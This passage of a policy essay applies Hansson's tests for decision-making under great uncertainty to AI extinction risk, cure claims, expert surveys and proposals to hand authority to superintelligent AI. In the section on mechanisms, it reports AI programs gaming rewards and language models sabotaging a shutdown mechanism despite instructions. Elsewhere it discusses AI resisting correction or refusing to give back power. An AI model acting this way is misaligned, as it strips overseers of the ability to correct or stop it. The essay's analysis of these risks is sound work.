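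People can invent an unlimited number of these arguments. Hansson warns against considering only those that others have already put forward, and against picking those that support one's own opinion. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (Hansson, 2020), he adds that the selection is especially likely to be biased when only one side of a debate has resourceful or passionate supporters.

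Hansson proposes two tests. The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite effect of the same action. For example, critics of nanotechnology may say that it could produce brain implants for controlling people's behaviour, but implants might also let disabled people move again. An argument against the action fails if the good effect is at least as plausible as the bad one and at least as urgent to bring about as the bad one is to prevent. The reverse holds for an argument for the action.

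In the scheme as Hansson writes it, a successful counterargument against a prohibition on A has the conclusion that A should be done. He corrects this in a note, saying that if the opposite effect is only equally urgent, it cancels the original argument but does not show that anyone should do A.

The test of alternative causes is whether something equally important could happen just as plausibly without the action. Critics have said that nanotechnology could widen the gap between people with and without access to it. Any useful new technology could do that, so the argument does not count against nanotechnology in particular. Similarly, the hope of cheap desalination does not favour nanotechnology until someone outlines how nanotechnology would achieve it, since biotechnology might do so instead.

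### Extinction and cures

The following applies Hansson's tests to two common claims, that advanced AI can lead to human extinction and that it can cure major diseases.

Under the test of alternative effects, the prospect of a cure for a disease does not defeat the extinction argument, because preventing extinction is more urgent. The possibility that AI could save humanity from an engineered virus is a stronger counterargument because it is just as urgent. If people know only that both outcomes are possible, they cannot call either one less plausible, so the two possibilities cancel out. Because of Hansson's caveat, this does not give anyone a reason to build advanced AI.

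The argument from cures also has a problem with this test, because AI that can cure diseases might help someone create one, and preventing that seems about as urgent as finding cures. A supporter of AI could answer that cures are more likely than attacks, but then she is no longer arguing from mere possibilities and has to offer evidence about likelihood.

The argument from cures resembles the one about desalination when we apply the test of alternative causes. Medical researchers might find the same cures without advanced AI, or with specialised programs that nobody expects to transform society. Patients care about when a cure arrives, so the best version of the argument is that advanced AI would find cures sooner, but this claim again needs evidence.

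The extinction argument is more complicated. Hansson's wording seems to let the possibility of nuclear war defeat it, since nuclear war might also destroy humanity and is just as urgent to prevent. That seems too quick, because nuclear war is possible with or without advanced AI, whereas losing control of AI would be an additional way for humanity to end. Whether refusing to build AI removes that additional danger depends on who refuses.

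| Who refrains | "AI can lead to extinction" | "AI can cure major diseases" |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Largely fails if rivals would soon build similar systems | Largely fails for the same reason |
| One country | Depends on its lead and on how other countries would respond | Depends on the same things |
| All developers together | Passes, because nobody would build the systems | Passes only if other research would be slower or would fail |

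Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe AI development as a race that "no one player can stop", which is the situation in the first row. A company still cannot use the test to excuse itself completely, because a leading company may set the pace for its rivals, and its systems may be more or less dangerous than theirs. If every company concludes that its own restraint is pointless, together they will produce the outcome they all wanted to avoid. The extinction argument is therefore a better reason for a joint agreement than for one company to stop alone.

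### Evidence of a mechanism

Learning more about competing possibilities is the way out of a stalemate between them. Hansson imagines someone who is told that cigarettes can kill him and replies that eggs and milk supposedly can too. The other speaker moves beyond mere possibility by answering that about half of smokers die prematurely from smoking.

Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, makes this part of a five-step procedure. The analyst:

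1. looks for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions
2. uses science to refute some of them or make them more specific
3. applies the two tests
4. judges how serious the remaining arguments are by their novelty, their lack of limits in space and time, and their interference with complex systems
5. looks for a course of action that people will be able to defend in retrospect.

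An argument about AI can show more than a mere possibility without a figure like the one for smoking. It needs a specific mechanism whose steps researchers can check, and the mechanism should be more likely under one option than another. Bales and colleagues describe such a mechanism. An AI system with almost any goal would have a use for resources and a reason to avoid being switched off, so it might seek power over people even if nobody intended it to.

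Evidence supports some of the steps. Bales and colleagues describe a program that was rewarded for points in a boat-racing game and learned to earn them by steering in circles instead of finishing the race. Another program learned to collect shields against monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. In 2025, Palisade Research reported experiments in which some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

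These findings make it hard to dismiss unintended goals and resistance to shutdown as science fiction. They do not establish the later steps, in which a system gains enough power to cause a catastrophe and nobody can stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the leading accounts of the shutdown problem support fears of an existential catastrophe, and suggests that a clearer view of the problem may undermine some traditional arguments for those fears. Bales and colleagues also report objections to the earlier steps. One is that the relevant goals are those developers give their systems, not all possible goals. Another is that advanced AI need not have goals of its own, as some researchers think.

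Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. This is a fair warning about the literature, but the review does not cover experiments published after their September 2024 search, and they excluded the preprints and blog posts where much of the debate takes place.

### Probabilities for a catastrophe

Many decision theorists would say that all this is a roundabout way of estimating probabilities. One of their arguments is that choices imply probability estimates anyway. Suppose a government gives up a benefit worth 1 unit to prevent a catastrophe that would do 1,000 units of harm. If it cares only about expected value, it must think the catastrophe has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. It might as well state the number, so that others can criticise it.

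Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, raise a similar suspicion that probabilities are hidden in robust satisficing, the rule that advocates of the computer-based methods described earlier usually use to choose a policy. They discuss an early version that ranks decisions by the share of acceptable long-run outcomes they keep open. This is equivalent to treating all the outcomes as equally probable and asking only whether each is acceptable. Hansson's phrase "not less plausible" may seem to hide probabilities too, but he replies that the condition is also met when people cannot tell which of two effects is more plausible, so they do not have to rank the effects.

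The argument from choices is weaker when the harms are unknown. The calculation needs a value for the catastrophe, and a government that rejects the new earthworm because of harms nobody has named has no such value. At most, an observer can find probabilities and values that fit the decision, but the government may not have used them, and they may not be a good basis for its next decision.

The other argument is that a rough estimate is better than none. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne divide the question of whether AI will destroy humanity into four smaller ones. Humanity survives if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, if people ban the research, if powerful systems have goals that lead them to spare humanity, or if people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. To get the probability of destruction, they estimate the chance that each safeguard fails,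 assuming the earlier ones have failed, and multiply the four estimates.

If each safeguard has an even chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. If each has a 9 in 10 chance of working, it is 1 in 10,000. Cappelen and his co-authors conclude that an optimist would need to be unreasonably confident to rule out a significant risk. They accept that uncertainty about the safeguards leads to a wide range of estimates. The method is useful because people who disagree must say which safeguard they trust.

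But somebody has to choose the structure before filling in the numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a different one:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that people develop transformative AI, p₂ that AI then takes over, p₃ that it has the wrong goals, and p₄ that it resists correction even though its goals are right. After a takeover, people are safe only if the AI has the right goals and also accepts correction. If each has an even chance, the probability of doom after a takeover is 75 per cent. In the model with four safeguards, either good goals or reliable oversight would be enough, so if each has an even chance, the probability of doom is 25 per cent once AI is extremely powerful. The models describe slightly different events, but the comparison shows how much a model's structure can affect its result.

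Hansson has a related objection to the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. If the outcomes are rain and no rain, the probability of no rain is 1/2. If someone divides rain into light and heavy, the probability of no rain falls to 1/3, although the weather is the same. He thinks people know too little about nanotechnology for any probability assessment of it to be meaningful, but his later article on quantification is more open to formal methods.

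Steele and Stefánsson take a position in between, accepting that a person cannot predict which new possibility will occur to her, and that discovering one may change her beliefs radically. But she can often predict that she will discover some. An engineer who has found unexpected faults in each of the last five models has good reason to expect more in the sixth. Steele and Stefánsson argue that standard theories of rational belief can accommodate such expectations without too radical a change. The engineer may therefore put a rough probability on finding a new fault, and use it to decide how long to test, even if she cannot say what the fault would do.

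A probability of catastrophe is most useful for the parts of the problem that people can describe. It can show that a danger deserves attention even under optimistic assumptions. It is much less useful for choosing between two policies when changing the model would shift the estimates by more than the difference between them.

### The status quo

Advice to avoid the more uncertain option seems to favour leaving things as they are, because people usually know more about the present than about any alternative. This would be unfair to people who are badly off now. A patient with an incurable disease, for example, has less reason than a healthy person to want things to stay the same.

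Hansson replies that non-interference applies only to a special category of issues, mainly ecosystems and other well-functioning systems that people do not understand well enough, so it is not general conservatism. These need not be the things that political conservatives want to preserve. Andreoletti and colleagues criticise the precautionary principle for not responding to different types of uncertainty and hazard, then cite Hansson's criteria as a way of dealing with severe uncertainty.

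The reply works better for earthworms than for AI. Transformative AI would affect almost every institution, so the special category becomes very large, and people disagree about which of those institutions function well. Hansson's later examples also show how precautions can outlast their reasons. He recalls that researchers suspended some experiments with modified DNA in July 1974 and resumed them with safeguards after a conference in February 1975. He thinks the evidence has long shown that they were right to resume, but some activists still describe the technology as largely unknown and potentially disastrous. Many countries likewise kept lifetime bans on blood donation by men who have sex with men after better tests had made such long bans unnecessary.

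With AI, it is unclear which option is the status quo. Companies are already developing more powerful systems, and a sudden worldwide ban would be a drastic intervention in the economy. Hansson's preference for piecemeal change counts against both very rapid deployment of transformative AI and an abrupt end to AI services that people already depend on. It fits better with slowing the development of new systems while people continue to use existing ones.

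## Disputed experts and unsettled values

Few legislators can check for themselves what advanced AI might do, so they rely on specialists. This exposes them to what Hansson calls uncertainty of reliance, the third of his four components of great uncertainty. Sometimes everyone agrees who the experts are, but the experts disagree, as the two toxicologists did about the town's well. At other times people disagree about who is an expert. The council would also face this problem if residents distrusted both toxicologists and preferred to ask a local doctor.

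In his 2004 paper on risk, Hansson argues that rationality cannot require people to treat experts as infallible. For a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of an accident at 1 in a million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she has made a serious mistake, in which case the chance of an accident is 1 in 100, the overall chance is about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possible mistake.

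### Strategies for disagreement among experts

When recognised experts disagree, Hansson advises following the majority unless a minority view supports a more cautious option, one whose worst case is less bad. If seven toxicologists think the well is safe and two think it could poison children, the council should close it, at least if the town has other water. The council can also ask the experts how strongly they hold their views and take that into account.

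When people dispute who the experts are, Hansson suggests dividing the question into parts until they can agree on experts for each part. Peer review can help establish who is competent in an academic field. Experts should explain their findings in terms that decision-makers understand, and trials can test their claims against experience.

The exception for cautious minorities needs a limit. Otherwise one alarmed scientist could stop anything, as the letter about polywater might have done. Hansson's 2004 paper suggests a limit. He thinks policymakers may act on evidence of danger that is too weak for a science textbook, but scientists should still assess it carefully. A minority would then need evidence that other specialists consider relevant, even if it does not convince them.

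### Two surveys on the future of AI

Two surveys from 2026 show how these strategies work for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting). *The AI expectations gap*, by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, compares the American public with the staff of Anthropic, where the survey was carried out.

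| | Forecasting Research Institute | Sacher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | August 2026 |
| Milestone | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery |
| Question | How likely is this before 2100, and if it happens, when? | Will AI be able to do this by 2030? |
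| Answer | Median expert: 80% likely, and 2050 if it happens. Median superforecaster: 80% and 2047 | Yes: 39% of US adults and 91% of staff |

Strictly, the institute asked when most of its panel would agree that such AI exists. The 2050 estimate is also easy to misread, because it applies only if the milestone is reached before 2100. A minister who hears only "experts say 2050" therefore gets a clear but wrong message. Someone who sees an 80 per cent chance of reaching the milestone before 2100, and considers 2050 the middle of the range if that happens, thinks there is only about a 40 per cent chance of reaching it by 2050. That person's estimate passes 50 per cent somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

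The Korean site PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) describes the design of the Anthropic survey. The 10,980 adults came from an opt-in online panel, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the population. The 1,334 employees answered an unweighted internal poll. Between 12 and 21 per cent of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. Employees did not have that option but could skip questions. In a new sample of adults polled in September, 44 per cent expected a Nobel-level discovery, up from 39 per cent in the first.

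The surveys do not contradict each other. AI might make a great discovery in chemistry by 2030 and still be worse than a good lawyer or hotel manager in 2045. The 91 per cent is also a share of people, not a probability, and does not measure how confident any of them are.

### What a majority means

A large majority of Anthropic's staff expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but most members of the public who answered do not. The staff may be better informed. According to IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report, they have larger budgets for AI tools and often try unreleased models. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI.

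However, the 1,334 employees' opinions are not independent. They use the same models, talk to each other, and chose to join a company that expects AI to be very powerful. Many may also profit if investors share that expectation. The poll covered every department, so some are presumably recruiters or accountants. Ignoring the employees would discard evidence from people who have used the newest systems, but counting each as a separate expert would give the most weight to the company with the most staff. It seems better to treat them as one well-informed source with an interest in the answer.

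A broader group gave a different result. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. They also found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts, so a median can obscure how widely experts' opinions vary.

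Splitting the question into parts helps more than counting how many people hold each view. Sacher and colleagues asked separately about what AI can do, how widely people will use it and how much time it saves, among other things. The public and the staff largely agree on what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. The groups differ on future progress and on time savings. Among adults who use AI at work, 26 per cent say that it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59 per cent of staff. A government could therefore ask independent testers about capabilities and labour economists about jobs. But no established field studies superintelligence by observing it, so peer review cannot be used to identify experts on it.

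Experts' stated confidence is most useful when they have had practice judging probabilities. Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that poor probability judgements are common where experts lack background data or do not learn how their earlier judgements turned out. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, but nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050, so great confidence in one may only reflect a confident personality.

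Short-term forecasts are easier to test. The institute's panel also predicted the longest software task that an AI model could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 2025 the median expert had given a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026.

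Both results are reasons to suspect that the panel's forecasts are too slow, although they do not refute them, since a 60 per cent chance by 2040 allows for an early success. The results are weaker evidence about when AI will outperform professionals in every office job, because that also depends on cost and on abilities that these tests do not measure.

### When both sides claim to be cautious

Hansson's exception for cautious minorities is easy to apply when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a minority of experts expects very powerful AI within five years. Hiring evaluators now would waste some salaries if these experts are wrong, but waiting could leave the government with nobody to test the systems if they are right.

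Supporters of a slowdown in AI development consider it cautious because people might lose control of systems they have built in a hurry, while opponents consider it reckless because an authoritarian state might overtake the countries that slow down. Each group can describe a disaster that follows from the other's policy, so calling one policy "cautious" does not settle which is better.

By Hansson's definition, we at least know to compare the worst outcomes. If one country slows down alone, a rival may dominate it or lose control of its own AI, so the worst outcome may be as bad as that of racing. If all the leading countries slow down and keep their agreement, both dangers shrink, and the slowdown looks more cautious. But an agreement needs enforcement, and some people fear a world authority strong enough to enforce it. Experts can say how likely such an authority is to abuse its power,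 but they have no special expertise on whether lasting tyranny would be better or worse than a high risk of extinction, because that is a question about values.

### Strategies for uncertain values

Uncertainty of values can arise in several ways. A minister may favour "human control" without having decided whether a doctor who always accepts a program's diagnosis is in control. Values may also conflict, or a decision may affect people whose values nobody knows, especially people not yet born.

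Decision-makers can ask living people what they want. In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that 48 per cent named curing serious diseases among their three biggest hopes for AI, while 64 per cent worried that it would put people out of work. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with Claude users, found that hope and alarm mostly coexisted within the same person. These answers show which values are at stake, but not how many job losses people would accept in exchange for a cure.

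When decisions affect future people, Hansson suggests relying on basic needs, such as food, health and staying alive. He also suggests looking for values that have lasted through history and preferring choices that later generations can reverse.

### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

A dispute in November 2026 is a hard test for these guides. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think people should use once statistics show they are safer. Mills also cited a February interview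 in which Amodei favoured leaving decisions to AI when lives and safety are at stake, though Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions.

Other AI leaders objected. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that expecting a handover is very common among people who work on AI safety, although not all of them welcome it.

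Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he distinguishes AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he would reject even if it were more efficient. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning while they build much the same products. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

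Basic needs are a reason to let AI do tasks that it does more safely than people. If AI drives more safely, for example, fewer pedestrians will be hit. But basic needs alone are not enough to decide who should govern. An AI government might feed everyone and cure their diseases while giving them no say in any decision, and it would still meet every need on a list limited to food, health and survival.

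History is a less certain guide. People have long resented rule by outsiders, and Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, appealed to an even older idea when he told Axios that God gave humanity, not robots, dominion over the earth. But people have also long deferred to doctors and ships' captains, and for most of history few people could vote. Whether self-determination counts as a lasting value depends on how broadly we describe it. Even if it does, that alone would not make it worth keeping, since slavery also lasted for thousands of years.

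The clearest guidance comes from asking whether a decision can be reversed, and this supports Amodei's distinction. A city that lets AI drive its buses can go back to human drivers while it still has some. A country that lets AI control its laws, courts and police may be unable to take that power back, because the system could refuse or because nobody remembers how to govern.

However, many decisions fall between a task and government. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That is technically a task, but it closely resembles governing. Delegating many separate tasks can also add up to a handover. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will eventually stop understanding finance, politics or science. In the institute's survey,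 58 per cent of experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Only 37 per cent of the public agreed, while 39 per cent of the public expected people to become worse at them. If the pessimists are right, a government that wants to be able to reverse a handover must keep training people to do work that AI already does better.

It would also be a mistake to justify a permanent handover by predicting that future people will be content with it. Children who grow up under AI rule may well approve of it, but the handover would have shaped their opinion.

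### The cost of keeping choices open

All this assumes that it is good to keep choices open, and not everyone agrees. Open choices are worth more to people who can wait. In Anthropic's interviews, a software engineer in Poland hoped that faster AI progress would help find a cure for their daughter's neural disorder, and said, "That's what matters most to me." If she died before a cure was found, that would be as irreversible as a bad constitution, so Hansson's guide gives reasons both for waiting and for moving faster.

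Part of the conflict disappears because a government can speed up medical research with AI and still keep the authority to approve drugs and set budgets. The child needs researchers to use AI to look for treatments, and regulators to assess the results quickly. Neither requires an AI that decides which treatments the country will pay for, let alone one that runs the country.

Some conflict remains, because a cure might depend on a more powerful general model, and rules that delay the model would then delay the cure. Someone who supports such a delay should say so openly, estimate how many patients it would harm, and explain why the danger it guards against is worse. Hansson's preference for reversible choices is a good reason to demand strong arguments for a permanent transfer of power, but a much weaker reason to make sick people wait for a treatment that would leave everyone else's choices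 unchanged.
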